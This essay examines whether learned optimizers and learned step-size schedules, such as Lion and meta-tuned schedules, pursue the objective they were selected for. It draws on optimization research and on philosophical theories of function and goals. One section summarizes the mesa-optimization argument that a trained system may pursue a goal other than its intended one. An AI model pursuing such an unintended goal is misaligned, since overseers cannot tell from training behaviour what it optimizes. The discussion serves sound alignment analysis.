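# Do learned update rules pursue the objective they were selected for?

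## Learned update rules and the question about their objectives

A learned update rule is a small program or neural network that changes another model's parameters during training, and that was itself found by an automated search for rules that train models well. Most large models still train with hand-written rules, mainly one called Adam. Learned rules remain rare in practice, though they now take much less computation to produce. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, February 2026) describes a rule that took 4.5 hours to produce on a graphics processor and then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than anything in the search that produced the rule.

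The search for an update rule needs an objective, usually a measure of how low the rule gets the error of the model it trains. It is natural to say that the resulting rule "tries" to lower this error, and theories of function and of agency disagree about whether that is true in any sense beyond the rule's having come out of the search.

### How a model is trained

A machine learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly on its own. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its gradient, computes the gradient again, and repeats.

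Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and the loss $(w-3)^2$. At $w=0$ the loss is 9 and the gradient, $2(w-3)$, is −6, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is $0 - 0.1\times(-6) = 0.6$, and the loss falls to 5.76. The gradient there is −4.8, so the next step goes to 1.08, and the loss falls to about 3.69. With a step size of 0.5, a single step from zero reaches 3, where the loss is zero. With a step size of 1.1, the first step overshoots to 6.6, where the loss is 12.96, and every later step raises it further.

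### Replacing the step with a function

In gradient descent the change to the parameters is a fixed formula: step size times gradient. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, put the output of a neural network in its place. With $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters after $t$ steps and $\ell$ for its loss, one step becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - U(\nabla \ell(\theta_t),\, s_t;\ \phi)$$

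Here $U$ is the update rule, $s_t$ holds running statistics such as averages of past gradients, and $\phi$ stands for the rule's own parameters. If $\phi$ is a single number and $U$ multiplies the gradient by it, the formula is gradient descent again, with $\phi$ as the step size; *Narrowing the Focus* (2024) gives this as the simplest learned optimizer there could be. (A learned optimizer is just an update rule whose parameters come from training.)

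Richer rules are still tiny. Several recent ones build on a network that, as Moudgil and colleagues describe it, takes 39 numbers for each parameter of the model, including its gradient, its current value and averages of its past gradients over several time spans. The network has two layers of four units each and 197 parameters in all. Because the same network runs separately for every parameter of the model, it can train models of any size.

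Running the rule for $T$ steps on some task is the inner loop, and $\ell$ is the inner loss. Something must also set $\phi$, and that is the job of the outer loop, which solves a second problem wrapped around the first:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ell(\theta_t)\right]$$

where each $\theta_t$ comes from running the inner loop with $\phi$. The whole expression after the "arg min" is the meta-objective: the inner loss averaged over a training run of $T$ steps (the horizon), and then over many tasks, each with its own data, starting parameters and loss. Adjusting $\phi$ to lower it is meta-training.

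Instead of averaging the loss over the run, an outer loop can use only the loss at the last step, or the loss on data that the model did not train on. Averaging penalises a slow start even if the final loss is low. Andrychowicz and colleagues first defined a good optimizer by the final loss, but trained theirs on the sum of the losses over all steps, because the final loss alone gave no separate training signal for earlier steps. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) returned to the final loss in *VeLO*, a far larger project at Google.

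The inner loss is used twice. In the inner loop, the rule receives the loss's gradient at every step. In the outer loop, losses from the run add up to a score. This score is never an input to $U$ and affects the rule only through changes to $\phi$ made from outside the rule.

### Two ways of running the outer loop

One method is to differentiate through training. In the one-parameter example, with step size $\phi$, the loss after $T$ steps is $9(1-2\phi)^{2T}$. After two steps at $\phi=0.1$ it is 3.69, and its derivative with respect to $\phi$ is about −36.9. A slightly larger step size would therefore have given a lower loss, so the outer loop raises $\phi$ a little, just as the inner loop raised $w$. A neural network's loss has no such simple formula, so software records every operation in the inner loop (researchers call this unrolling) and works backwards through the record by the chain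 rule. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) trained its optimizers this way for 5,000 outer steps, each with a gradient averaged over 32 inner runs.

Over long runs, the derivative can become enormous because it contains products with one factor for nearly every inner step. In the example, each factor is $1-2\phi$. At $\phi=1.1$ the factor is −1.2, and after fifty steps the derivative exceeds a hundred billion. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, derived the general version, in which the curvature of the loss replaces the 2. They also showed how jagged the outer problem can become by running gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, on the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has two valleys. Low momentum left $w$ in the nearer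 valley, and higher momentum took it across to the deeper one. As the runs grew longer, the plot of final loss against momentum developed near-vertical cliffs, where a tiny change in momentum sent the model to a different valley.

Cutting the run into short segments and differentiating through each one separately keeps the values from growing too large, but the resulting gradient omits effects that take longer than a segment to appear. Metz and colleagues found that it can even point in the wrong direction. However, *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) explains why, for iterative algorithms in general, leaving the earliest steps out of the differentiation can improve the derivatives.

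Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through training altogether. The outer loop adds small random changes to $\phi$, runs the inner loop with each altered rule, and moves $\phi$ towards the changes that gave better scores. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made the method popular for training game-playing networks, though it goes back to the 1970s. If $J(\phi)$ is the meta-objective and $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ are random changes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate of the gradient is

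$$\hat{g} = \frac{\epsilon_1 J(\phi+\epsilon_1) + \dots + \epsilon_n J(\phi+\epsilon_n)}{n\,\sigma^2}$$

and the outer loop steps against it, since here a low $J$ is good. In the example, let $\phi$ be 0.1 and try changes of +0.05 and −0.05. Two inner steps at a step size of 0.15 end with a loss of 2.16, and two at 0.05 end with 5.90. With $\sigma$ set to 0.05 the formula gives −37.4, close to the exact −36.9, and it needed only two numbers from two finished runs.

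Because the estimate averages over a neighbourhood of rules, it also smooths the cliffs. Metz and colleagues computed both kinds of gradient on a smoothed version of the meta-objective. Early in meta-training, the differentiated gradient had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower than the estimated one, but by the end its variance was about twenty orders of magnitude higher.

The basic method takes a lot of computation, because every altered rule has to complete a training run before each change to $\phi$. Moudgil and colleagues used a variant that changes $\phi$ after every fifty inner steps, within runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. It keeps a running total of the random alterations to account for effects that take longer than fifty steps to appear.

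Evolution strategies use only the score from each run. If two rules score equally, the outer loop treats them alike, even if one reaches a low loss by steady descent and the other by some strange route. Differentiation uses far more detail about the run but improves the same score. Neither method checks whether the rule contains any representation of the meta-objective.

### Optimized for, and optimizing for

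In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized for, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for, if anything. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

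Their example of a thing with a purpose but no goal is a bottle cap. A designer searched through possible shapes for one that would keep the water in, but the cap itself does no searching.

The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan argues that a good definition of an optimizer should depend on a system's internal workings, though he admits that he doesn't have one. He rejects the idea that a thing optimizes whatever would be much lower without it. By that definition, a bottle cap optimizes the water level in the bottle. Filan's liver would also optimize his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without a liver, but it seems wrong to call it an optimizer for that reason.

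Even a system that does search can pursue a goal other than the one it was selected for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may end up searching for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which from its behavior in the training mazes. The difference would show in a maze with blue doors and some red furniture.

Learned update rules fit this scheme awkwardly. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through parameter settings for a low loss. A learned rule does the same job, so the process it drives also seems to be optimization, with the inner loss as its objective. But the rule is also, like the cap, the product of another search, which optimized for the meta-objective. The paper mentions learned optimizers but sets them aside because its subject is the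 mesa-optimizer, a trained model that searches using an objective represented inside it. This leaves the question about update rules open, and there are four competing positions on it.

On the selection view, the rule pursues the meta-objective because the outer loop shaped and kept it for doing well on that measure. But in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) attributes goals only to systems with a history of learning or selection over whole episodes, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. On the deflationary view, being learned gives a rule no more agency than a hand-written one has, so anyone who denies that Adam has goals should deny that learned rules have them too. On the representation-and-search view, the rule pursues the meta-objective only if it internally represents that objective and selects among possible updates accordingly. On the behavioural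 view, the rule's objective is whichever one best predicts what it does across many situations, whatever the mechanism.

### Which system is in question

"The learned optimizer" can mean at least three things, so none of these answers can be right or wrong until we specify which one it is about.

The narrowest is the frozen rule, $U$ with $\phi$ fixed after meta-training. People download and use this version, and Andrychowicz and colleagues tested it when they froze their optimizer's parameters to measure its performance. A frozen rule may still carry running statistics from step to step, but its response to a given history never changes. The meta-objective plays no part in its operation. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that once training is over, what a learned algorithm does no longer depends on the objective that shaped it.

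During meta-training, by contrast, the rule is part of a larger process in which scores on the meta-objective change $\phi$. With a different meta-objective, that process would begin to produce a different rule. It is therefore much easier to say that the rule and the outer loop together pursue the meta-objective, though the outer loop may be mostly responsible. But the two cannot always be separated this way, because learned update rules can also make the outer updates. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021) started with ten randomly initialized learned optimizers and used learned optimizers for the outer updates as well, while a selection procedure compared pairs on a hundred tasks and kept the better one. Progress was slow at first and sped up as the rules improved, because better rules were also better at improving themselves.

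The remaining candidate is the frozen rule together with the loss whose gradients it receives. By itself, $U$ only turns gradients and statistics into parameter changes, which doesn't determine which quantity should fall. Plain gradient descent, for example, raises $\ell$ if it is given the gradients of $-\ell$ instead of $\ell$. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained their rule on four small image-classification tasks and then used it, unchanged, on language models and Atari games, where the losses were quite different. If the system includes the loss, each of those runs was a new system with a new inner objective. Otherwise, every run used the same system, and its objective, if it has one, cannot be any particular inner loss.

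## A learned step size, and which objective it could be said to pursue

The smallest learned rule is plain gradient descent whose step sizes come from an outer loop. One step is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient on a small random batch of data and therefore a noisy version of the true gradient. The rule's parameters are the whole schedule $\alpha_0, \alpha_1, \dots$ or a few numbers that generate it. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, tuned just two in one of their experiments, the initial step size $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$ in

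$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1+t/5000)^{\beta}}$$

Once meta-training ends, only these two numbers remain from the outer loop. They can't contain a description of an objective, so anyone who says that this rule pursues one must infer it from how the rule's steps change the loss or from how the outer loop selected the numbers.

### Candidate objectives

At least seven things could be the objective:

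- a lower inner loss after the next step;
- a lower average loss over the run;
- a lower loss at the end of the run;
- a lower loss on held-out data, meaning data that the model did not train on;
- a better expected score over the meta-training tasks;
- a better expected score over all the tasks on which someone might use the rule;
- useful models, which is what the designers wanted.

A complete candidate objective must specify how to score one training run and what range of tasks to average the scores over. The designers' aim is different in that no outer loop computes it.

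Training loss and held-out loss diverge when a model overfits. In their 2018 work on unstable meta-training, Metz and colleagues trained some optimizers (small networks, not single step sizes) to lower the training loss of image classifiers over 10,000 steps, and others to lower the validation loss. The optimizers trained to lower training loss did so faster than carefully tuned hand-written rules but did poorly on test data. Those trained to lower validation loss reached a lower test loss than the hand-written rules.

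The range of meta-training tasks matters even when the learned rule is a single step size. A step size of 0.5 reached the minimum in one step in the earlier one-parameter example, where the curvature was 2, but it diverges on a quadratic loss with a curvature above 4. If every meta-training task has a curvature below 4, the outer loop never scores this step size on a task where it diverges.

A step-size schedule can reach a low final loss on the right task and still not produce the model its designers wanted. Language models usually train with a step size that rises at first (the warmup) and often decays later. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared decaying schedules with one that stays constant after warmup, in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Decay can give the better model at the end of pre-training, but the constant schedule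 consistently gave the better model after fine-tuning, the further training on example answers that prepares a model for use. An outer loop that selected schedules by pre-training loss could therefore choose one that its designers would reject.

### Short-horizon bias

The most studied conflict is between lowering the loss at the next step and lowering it by the end of the run. To save computation, researchers scored rules over hundreds of inner steps and hoped the results would carry over to much longer training. Wu and colleagues showed that such scores favour step sizes that are far too small, and named the effect short-horizon bias.

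They explained it with a noisy quadratic loss, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\theta_i^2$, in which each direction $i$ has its own curvature $h_i$ and its own gradient noise with variance $v_i$. Let $A_i$ be the mean square of $\theta_i$ over many runs. Without momentum, one step of size $\alpha$ changes it to

$$A_i' = (1-\alpha h_i)^2A_i + \alpha^2 v_i$$

The first term shrinks the existing error and the second adds new error from the noise. The expected loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_iA_i$, plus a constant noise term that no step size can alter. Setting the derivative of the next loss to zero gives the greedy step size, the best one if only the next step counts:

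$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2A_i}{\sum_i \left(h_i^3A_i + h_iv_i\right)}$$

This example has two directions, with curvatures 1 and 0.01, noise variances equal to the curvatures, and starting mean squares of 1 and 100. Each direction contributes 0.5 to the starting loss, which is 1 excluding the constant (also 1 here). The greedy schedule's step size starts at 0.505, falls to 0.09 after ten steps and ends near 0.02. The table compares this schedule with a constant step size of 0.5 and with a late-decay schedule that takes eighty steps of size 1, then twenty of sizes 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/21.

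| Expected loss | Greedy | Constant 0.5 | Late decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.990 |
| After 10 steps | 0.525 | 0.619 | 0.909 |
| After 50 steps | 0.472 | 0.470 | 0.685 |
| After 80 steps | 0.462 | 0.392 | 0.602 |
| After 100 steps | 0.457 | 0.351 | 0.121 |
| Average over the run | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The greedy schedule has the lowest loss for almost half the run and then barely improves. At the end, the steep direction contributes only 0.006 to its loss and the shallow direction 0.450. Reducing the shallow direction's loss takes many large steps, because a step of size $\alpha$ removes only about $2\alpha$ per cent of it. Large steps also keep the steep direction noisy, so shrinking them always lowers the loss immediately. But the same gain is available in the last twenty steps, after large steps have reduced the shallow direction's loss. Late decay has by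 far the lowest final loss and the worst average loss, so an outer loop choosing among these three schedules would rank it first if it scored final loss and last if it scored average loss.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in a quadratic with 1,000 directions, where they tuned momentum as well as step size. After 250 steps, the loss was 63.86 with the greedy schedule, 42.19 with the best fixed setting, and 4.25 with a schedule tuned for the final loss. The last schedule kept the step size high for the first 50 steps, during which the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell.

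The bias also appeared in real networks. When the researchers tuned $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$ for a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best $\beta$ for a horizon of 100 steps was more than a hundred times the best one for 20,000, so the step size decayed much sooner. They then ran both schedules for 20,000 steps, and the short-horizon one ended with a training loss over a thousand times higher. The gap in classification errors was smaller. In another experiment, the outer loop adjusted the step size during training by looking five steps ahead, and it soon cut the step size to almost nothing from every starting value. When the researchers removed the noise by using a single batch of data for the whole look-ahead, the step sizes instead became huge and training became unstable.

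They also warned that a weak outer loop can hide the problem by getting stuck at settings that happen to work well over long runs. In that case, a better outer loop would produce worse training.

### Longer horizons and better signals

Micaelli and Storkey (2020), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization Over Long Horizons*, saw this in practice. They found that good results from greedy tuning often required a very slow outer loop and hand-picked starting values to keep the step size from collapsing. They concluded that greedy tuning solves for the wrong objective. Instead, they differentiate through about 10,000 steps, and keep the problem manageable by sharing one step size across each block of neighbouring steps, for instance ten values for a run of 10,000. Sharing averages out noise in the derivatives but introduces an error if the best step size changes within a block. On an image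 classifier, their method clearly beat the greedy ones and was about twenty times faster than the next best method, which relied on trial and error.

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, kept the short segments but introduced the running total of random changes that Moudgil and colleagues later used. They tested it on the MNIST schedule from Wu and colleagues, with runs of 5,000 steps split into segments of 10 or 100 steps. Ordinary evolution strategies on those segments settled on poor values of $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$, while the version with the running total found the right values. More recent methods extend long-horizon meta-training to larger learned optimizers.

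How much a longer horizon helps depends on the task. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) reports that tuning over the full run brought large gains on small regression datasets but little on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The suggested explanation, that the regression problems more closely resemble the clean quadratic, is speculation from a few experiments.

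Language-model training still has the conflict between early and later loss. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained models of 60 to 350 million parameters with a linear warmup followed by a constant step size. At high peak step sizes, a longer warmup could give a worse loss at first and a better one later, even when both runs were stable and both warmups had long finished. Their best runs used 23 to 39 per cent of 128,000 steps for warmup.

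They explain the reversal with a noiseless quadratic. Suppose the peak step size times the curvature is 1.999 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a shallow one. At the peak, each step leaves 99.8 per cent of the loss in the steep direction, because the parameter jumps across the valley to almost the same height. Smaller steps would remove that loss quickly, and a long warmup includes more of them. The warmup slows progress in the shallow direction, but each step at the peak leaves only 98 per cent of the loss there, so over a long run the steep direction matters more.

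Wu and colleagues concluded that short-horizon bias requires noise, since greedy tuning is optimal on a noiseless quadratic. However, their greedy method can choose a new step size and momentum at every step, whereas Topollai and Choromanska allow only a warmup and a plateau. Whether tuning for the next step conflicts with tuning for the end of the run therefore depends on which schedules the outer loop can choose from, as well as on the task.

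Short runs can still be useful if someone models how the best schedule changes with run length. Topollai and Choromanska fitted a formula to the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose warmups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, the chosen warmups came within about 0.002 of the best loss among those tested, compared with 0.014 for a fixed target of 1,000 steps.

### Many objectives, one schedule

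In all these cases, the candidate objectives select different schedules. It is just as easy to find cases where they select the same schedule, and these cases are a problem for the selection view.

Suppose every meta-training task has a single direction with curvature 1, noise variance 1 and a starting mean square of 1. The greedy schedule is then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Wu and colleagues proved that with only one direction, greedy step sizes also give the lowest expected loss at any final step. The same schedule therefore minimizes the next loss, the average loss and the final loss for every horizon. It also minimizes held-out loss if the held-out data come from the same distribution. An outer loop that worked well would produce this schedule whichever of these losses it used as its score.

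If selection for any of these objectives would have produced the same schedule, we can't infer which one it pursues from the fact that it was selected. Running it on a new problem doesn't settle the question either. On the problem with two directions, it ends at a loss of about 0.46, almost the same as the greedy schedule. It could be pursuing the next-step loss, but an outer loop that targeted the final loss on the original tasks would have produced the same schedule and therefore the same result.

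This is a harder case than the maze program, where a maze with blue doors could at least show what the program searches for. A list of step sizes contains no such fact to discover. (Philosophers of biology face a similar problem when one trait has several useful effects.)

### Can the outer loop's history settle it?

The natural reply is that the outer loop used only one of these scores, computed over a particular number of steps on particular tasks, and that we could identify it from the loop's code and logs. Two identical schedules could then have different objectives because of their different histories. Someone who thinks that objectives come from selection should be willing to accept this, even though it sounds odd.

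The reply gives a clear answer when the outer loop directly improves the score its designers wrote down. Wu and colleagues took care to ensure this in their MNIST experiment by using exact derivatives and thousands of outer updates. By this standard, the objective of the schedule they tuned over 100 steps was a low loss within 100 steps, and it achieved that. At 20,000 steps, it failed at what the researchers would have wanted rather than at its objective. The reply also rules out producing useful models and performing well on all possible tasks as the objective, because neither was ever part of the score.

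The objective of a learned step size is much less clear when the signal that changes the rule differs from the stated score, which is common. One cause is cutting runs into segments. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's step size on MNIST, starting from 0.001, which was already close to the best value. Every run had 10,000 inner steps, but the outer loop differentiated through segments of various lengths. With short segments, it lowered the step size and made the stated score worse. Vicol and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because their two outer loops had the same stated score, the total training loss over 5,000 steps, but produced different schedules. If the stated score determines the objective, both schedules have the same objective and one is bad at it, but if the signal determines it, they have different objectives.

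A surrogate loss changes the target itself. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, begin by training a learned optimizer to copy the updates of a hand-written one. The meta-objective at outer step $t$ is

$$(1-a_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + a_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

with $a_t$ rising from 0 to 1. At the start, the inner loss has no weight at all, and the outer loop rewards only similarity to the expert's updates in direction and size. By the end, only the inner loss counts. Both phases may leave their mark on the finished rule, and the history doesn't say whether its objective is the last score, the whole sequence or some mixture. One could stipulate that the last score wins, but this would need a reason beyond the historical record.

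Normalizing gradients changes the objective less visibly. The meta-objective of *VeLO* is the final training loss, but Metz and colleagues scaled the outer gradient from each task to length one before averaging, because losses on different tasks have very different sizes. Suppose that a single step size $\phi$ has the scores $(\phi-0.1)^2$, $(\phi-0.2)^2$ and $(\phi-0.9)^2$ on three tasks. Their average is lowest at 0.4. With gradients of length one, each task contributes only a direction, and the outer loop settles at 0.2, the middle of the three best values. It has in effect minimized the sum of the distances $|\phi-0.1|$, $|\phi-0.2|$ and $|\phi-0.9|$ instead of the average score.

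Clipping, which caps large gradients, has similar effects. Vicol and colleagues clipped their outer gradients when they meta-trained a learned optimizer. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that with noisy gradients, clipped gradient descent can settle at points that are not optimal for the stated objective. In an example from *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), half the gradients come from $\frac{1}{2}x^2$ and half from $\frac{1}{2}(x+r)^2$, with $r$ above zero. The average of the two functions has its minimum at $-r/2$, but clipping at the median gradient size can make $x$ settle at 0. *U-Clip* (2023) gives a pair of problems whose gradients become indistinguishable after clipping, so even a complete record of the clipped gradients would not show which objective had produced them.

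A defender of the historical reply could say that the objective is whatever the signal actually lowers, rather than the stated score. This works for the three step sizes, where the sum of distances can serve as the objective. But with two or more parameters, gradients scaled to length one need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no quantity that the signal consistently lowers. This can also happen without scaling. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, many algorithms use a standard update but leave out a discount factor that the underlying theorem requires. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the expected update then need not be the gradient of any function, and that on some tasks it drives the system towards the worst possible behaviour.

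These histories also involve more than one kind of selection. Metz and colleagues meta-trained optimizers from several random initializations and kept the one that did best on the stated score, but the smoothed and noisy gradients had already shaped every candidate. Anyone who says that selection fixes a rule's objective has to say which of these processes counts, and the history alone doesn't determine that.

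## Adam and Lion: does being selected for an objective give a rule that objective?

Lion is an update rule found by an evolutionary search at Google. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the search in enough detail to identify the score that decided which programs left descendants, and the finished rule is short enough to read in full. Lion is therefore a good test of the selection view's main claim, that a rule pursues whatever effect a search selected it for. People wrote Adam by hand and kept it because it trained models well, which makes it a useful comparison.

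### Two rules of a few lines

For every parameter of the model, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and another of the squared gradient, $v$. With the default constants, one step is

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.999\,v_{t-1} + 0.001\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a parameter's gradients keep roughly the same sign and size, the fraction is close to 1 or −1 and the parameter moves by about $\alpha$. If they keep changing sign, they cancel in $m$ but not in $v$, and the step is much smaller. Kingma and Ba designed the rule in *Adam* (2014) to combine the advantages of the earlier rules AdaGrad and RMSProp. They also wanted a step size that people could set without much tuning.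 This seems to have mattered, since *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) attributes Adam's wide adoption to default settings that work well on very different problems.

Lion keeps only one running average and uses only the sign of what it computes:

$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

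$$m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero. The example again uses the loss $(w-3)^2$, with $w=0$, $m=0$, a step size of 0.1 and no weight decay. The gradient is −6, so $c$ is −0.6, its sign is −1, and $w$ moves up to 0.1. The running average becomes −0.06. A gradient of −0.006 would have moved $w$ the same distance. Adam's first step with $\alpha=0.1$ also moves $w$ to 0.1, because its fraction is −6/6. The two rules differ more when gradients are noisy, because noise shortens Adam's steps but not Lion's.

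### How the search scored and filtered programs

The search worked on short programs. Each program received the model's parameters, their gradients, a scheduled step size and two stored variables, and returned a change to the parameters. The loss was not an input. Each line applied one of 45 mathematical functions. The search started from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. In each cycle, it compared two programs drawn at random and copied the better one. It then inserted, deleted or altered a line in the copy, and removed the oldest program.

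A program's score was how well a small model trained with it performed on held-out data. Image classifiers were scored on accuracy and language models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each evaluation took at most twenty minutes on a single chip. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but evaluated only 20,000 to 30,000, because the software reused the earlier score when a program computed the same thing as a previous one. Selection clearly mattered, because when the researchers tried more than two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, the best was still far worse than AdamW.

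Programs that scored well on small tasks didn't always do well on larger ones. In about half of fifty runs, performance on a larger task began to fall early in the search, while scores on the small tasks were still rising. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times the size of the small ones, and if a program beat a baseline there, they tried it on a task a hundred times the size.

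Chen and colleagues also simplified the winning program by hand. They removed two lines that clipped the gradient and took its arcsine, which did no harm, and a line that computed a hyperbolic cosine nothing later used. They replaced three lines that divided a number by the square root of its own square with a single sign function. Finally, they merged two averaging lines into one, rounding the evolved constants, 0.899 and 1.109, to get a combined decay of about 0.99. Without rounding, the decay is 0.997, which spreads the average over roughly 330 past steps instead of 100. The published rule is therefore similar but not identical to the program that won the search, and its constants come partly from this hand editing.

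### Function, content and goal

A history like this could support three conclusions. The first is that the rule has a function, an effect that explains why the rule is there but that the rule may fail to produce. The second is that some variable in the rule has content, so that it represents something and can misrepresent it. The third is that the rule has a goal, an outcome towards which it directs its steps. The claim that Lion pursues an objective requires the rule to have a goal, but most of the theories behind the selection view only account for functions.

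Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions" is the modern starting point for these theories, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, described much of the later work as refinement of its idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Wright's 1976 version, on which Z is the function of X if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. Lion and Adam both meet this definition, since people keep their code in software libraries because models trained with them do well. But the definition also wrongly counts letting current through as the function of a man's grip on an electrified pole, since the grip persists because the current it lets through stops him from letting go. Wright later conceded the point and required that the effect be beneficial.

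Wright's separate formula for behaviour does yield goals. It says that an animal does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency. But Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, objects that this "because" never refers to any causal history. As she reads him, the evidence for this causal claim is just a strong correlation between what the animal is disposed to do and what tends to bring about G. On that reading, a goal depends on the animal's present dispositions, not on how it came to have them.

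In Millikan's own theory, first set out in a 1984 book, a thing's function depends entirely on history. Roughly, a thing has the proper function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and it exists because they did F. It can also derive F from its producer, if the producer's function is to bring about F by making such things. Every installed copy of Lion meets the first condition. A newly mutated program that had not yet trained anything could meet only the second, and only if the search had the function of producing good rules.

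The theory has the advantage of allowing for failure. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a copy of Lion with a plus sign where the minus should be would still have the function of training models well, although it would ruin them. Millikan also gives proper functions to conscious intentions, and holds that these functions coincide with what the intentions are about. This connects functions with goals, but an intention already represents an outcome.

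Karen Neander's 1991 definition is narrower because she wrote it for physiology. She defines an organ's function as what organs of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors or their relatives reproduce, and that caused natural selection of the genes behind the organ. This definition covers hearts, but it covers Lion only by analogy.

Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, drops the requirement of reproduction. An activity need only have helped its bearer persist where rivals in the same population did not. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, describes a population as individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. The programs in Lion's search were a population in this sense, because a program's chance of being copied depended on which rival it met. The later filter fits less clearly, since each candidate passed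 or failed against a fixed baseline regardless of how the others did. A step size tuned by differentiation seems to fall outside the theory, because the outer loop keeps adjusting a single version of the step size, which therefore has no rivals.

Under the account in Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the tuned step size would have a "task function". A system has a task function if it produces an outcome robustly, from varied inputs and in varied conditions, and if natural selection, learning from feedback or, for artefacts, deliberate design has stabilized this ability. Adam was deliberately designed, so it qualifies too. The system's internal states have content when they carry information that the system uses to produce the outcome, but the system doesn't have to represent the outcome itself.

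### What learning explains

Fred Dretske comes closest to explaining how a history of learning could give a system a goal. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ringing, and the electrician's wiring is the structuring cause because it explains why pressing that button rings a bell rather than opening a garage door.

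Dretske argued that learning can do the electrician's job. Suppose an animal has an internal state C that indicates a condition F, and the animal is rewarded when C triggers a movement M. Learning then connects C to M because C indicates F. C thereby acquires the function of indicating F and can represent F even when F is absent. What C represents then helps explain the animal's behavior, although the explanation depends on the animal's past learning.

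This fits one part of Lion quite well. The running average $m$ indicates the direction of recent gradients, and the search favoured programs that used such an average to choose the direction of the step. If the search counts as learning, $m$ may well represent something about gradients. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) follows Millikan in determining a signal's content by looking at whatever uses the signal. For example, a monkey's alarm call gets its truth conditions from the behaviour of the monkeys that respond to it. In Lion, the next line uses the sign of $c$ to move the parameter, so the content of $c$ might be something like "lower this parameter". Neither content is about accuracy on held-out data.

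Dretske's theory requires more than this for a goal. He treats a basic desire as an internal state that makes some outcome rewarding, so that getting the outcome changes later behaviour. The frozen rule has nothing like that, but the search does, because validation scores determined which programs it copied. The search is therefore a better candidate for desiring accurate models in Dretske's sense, though even that is a stretch. Dretske also refused to explain instincts this way. He argued that natural selection explains why animals with a certain wiring exist, but that it did not rewire the individual animal in response to what its states indicate. An installed copy of Lion looks more like an animal with an instinct than one that has learned something.

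### Why Lion plausibly has a function

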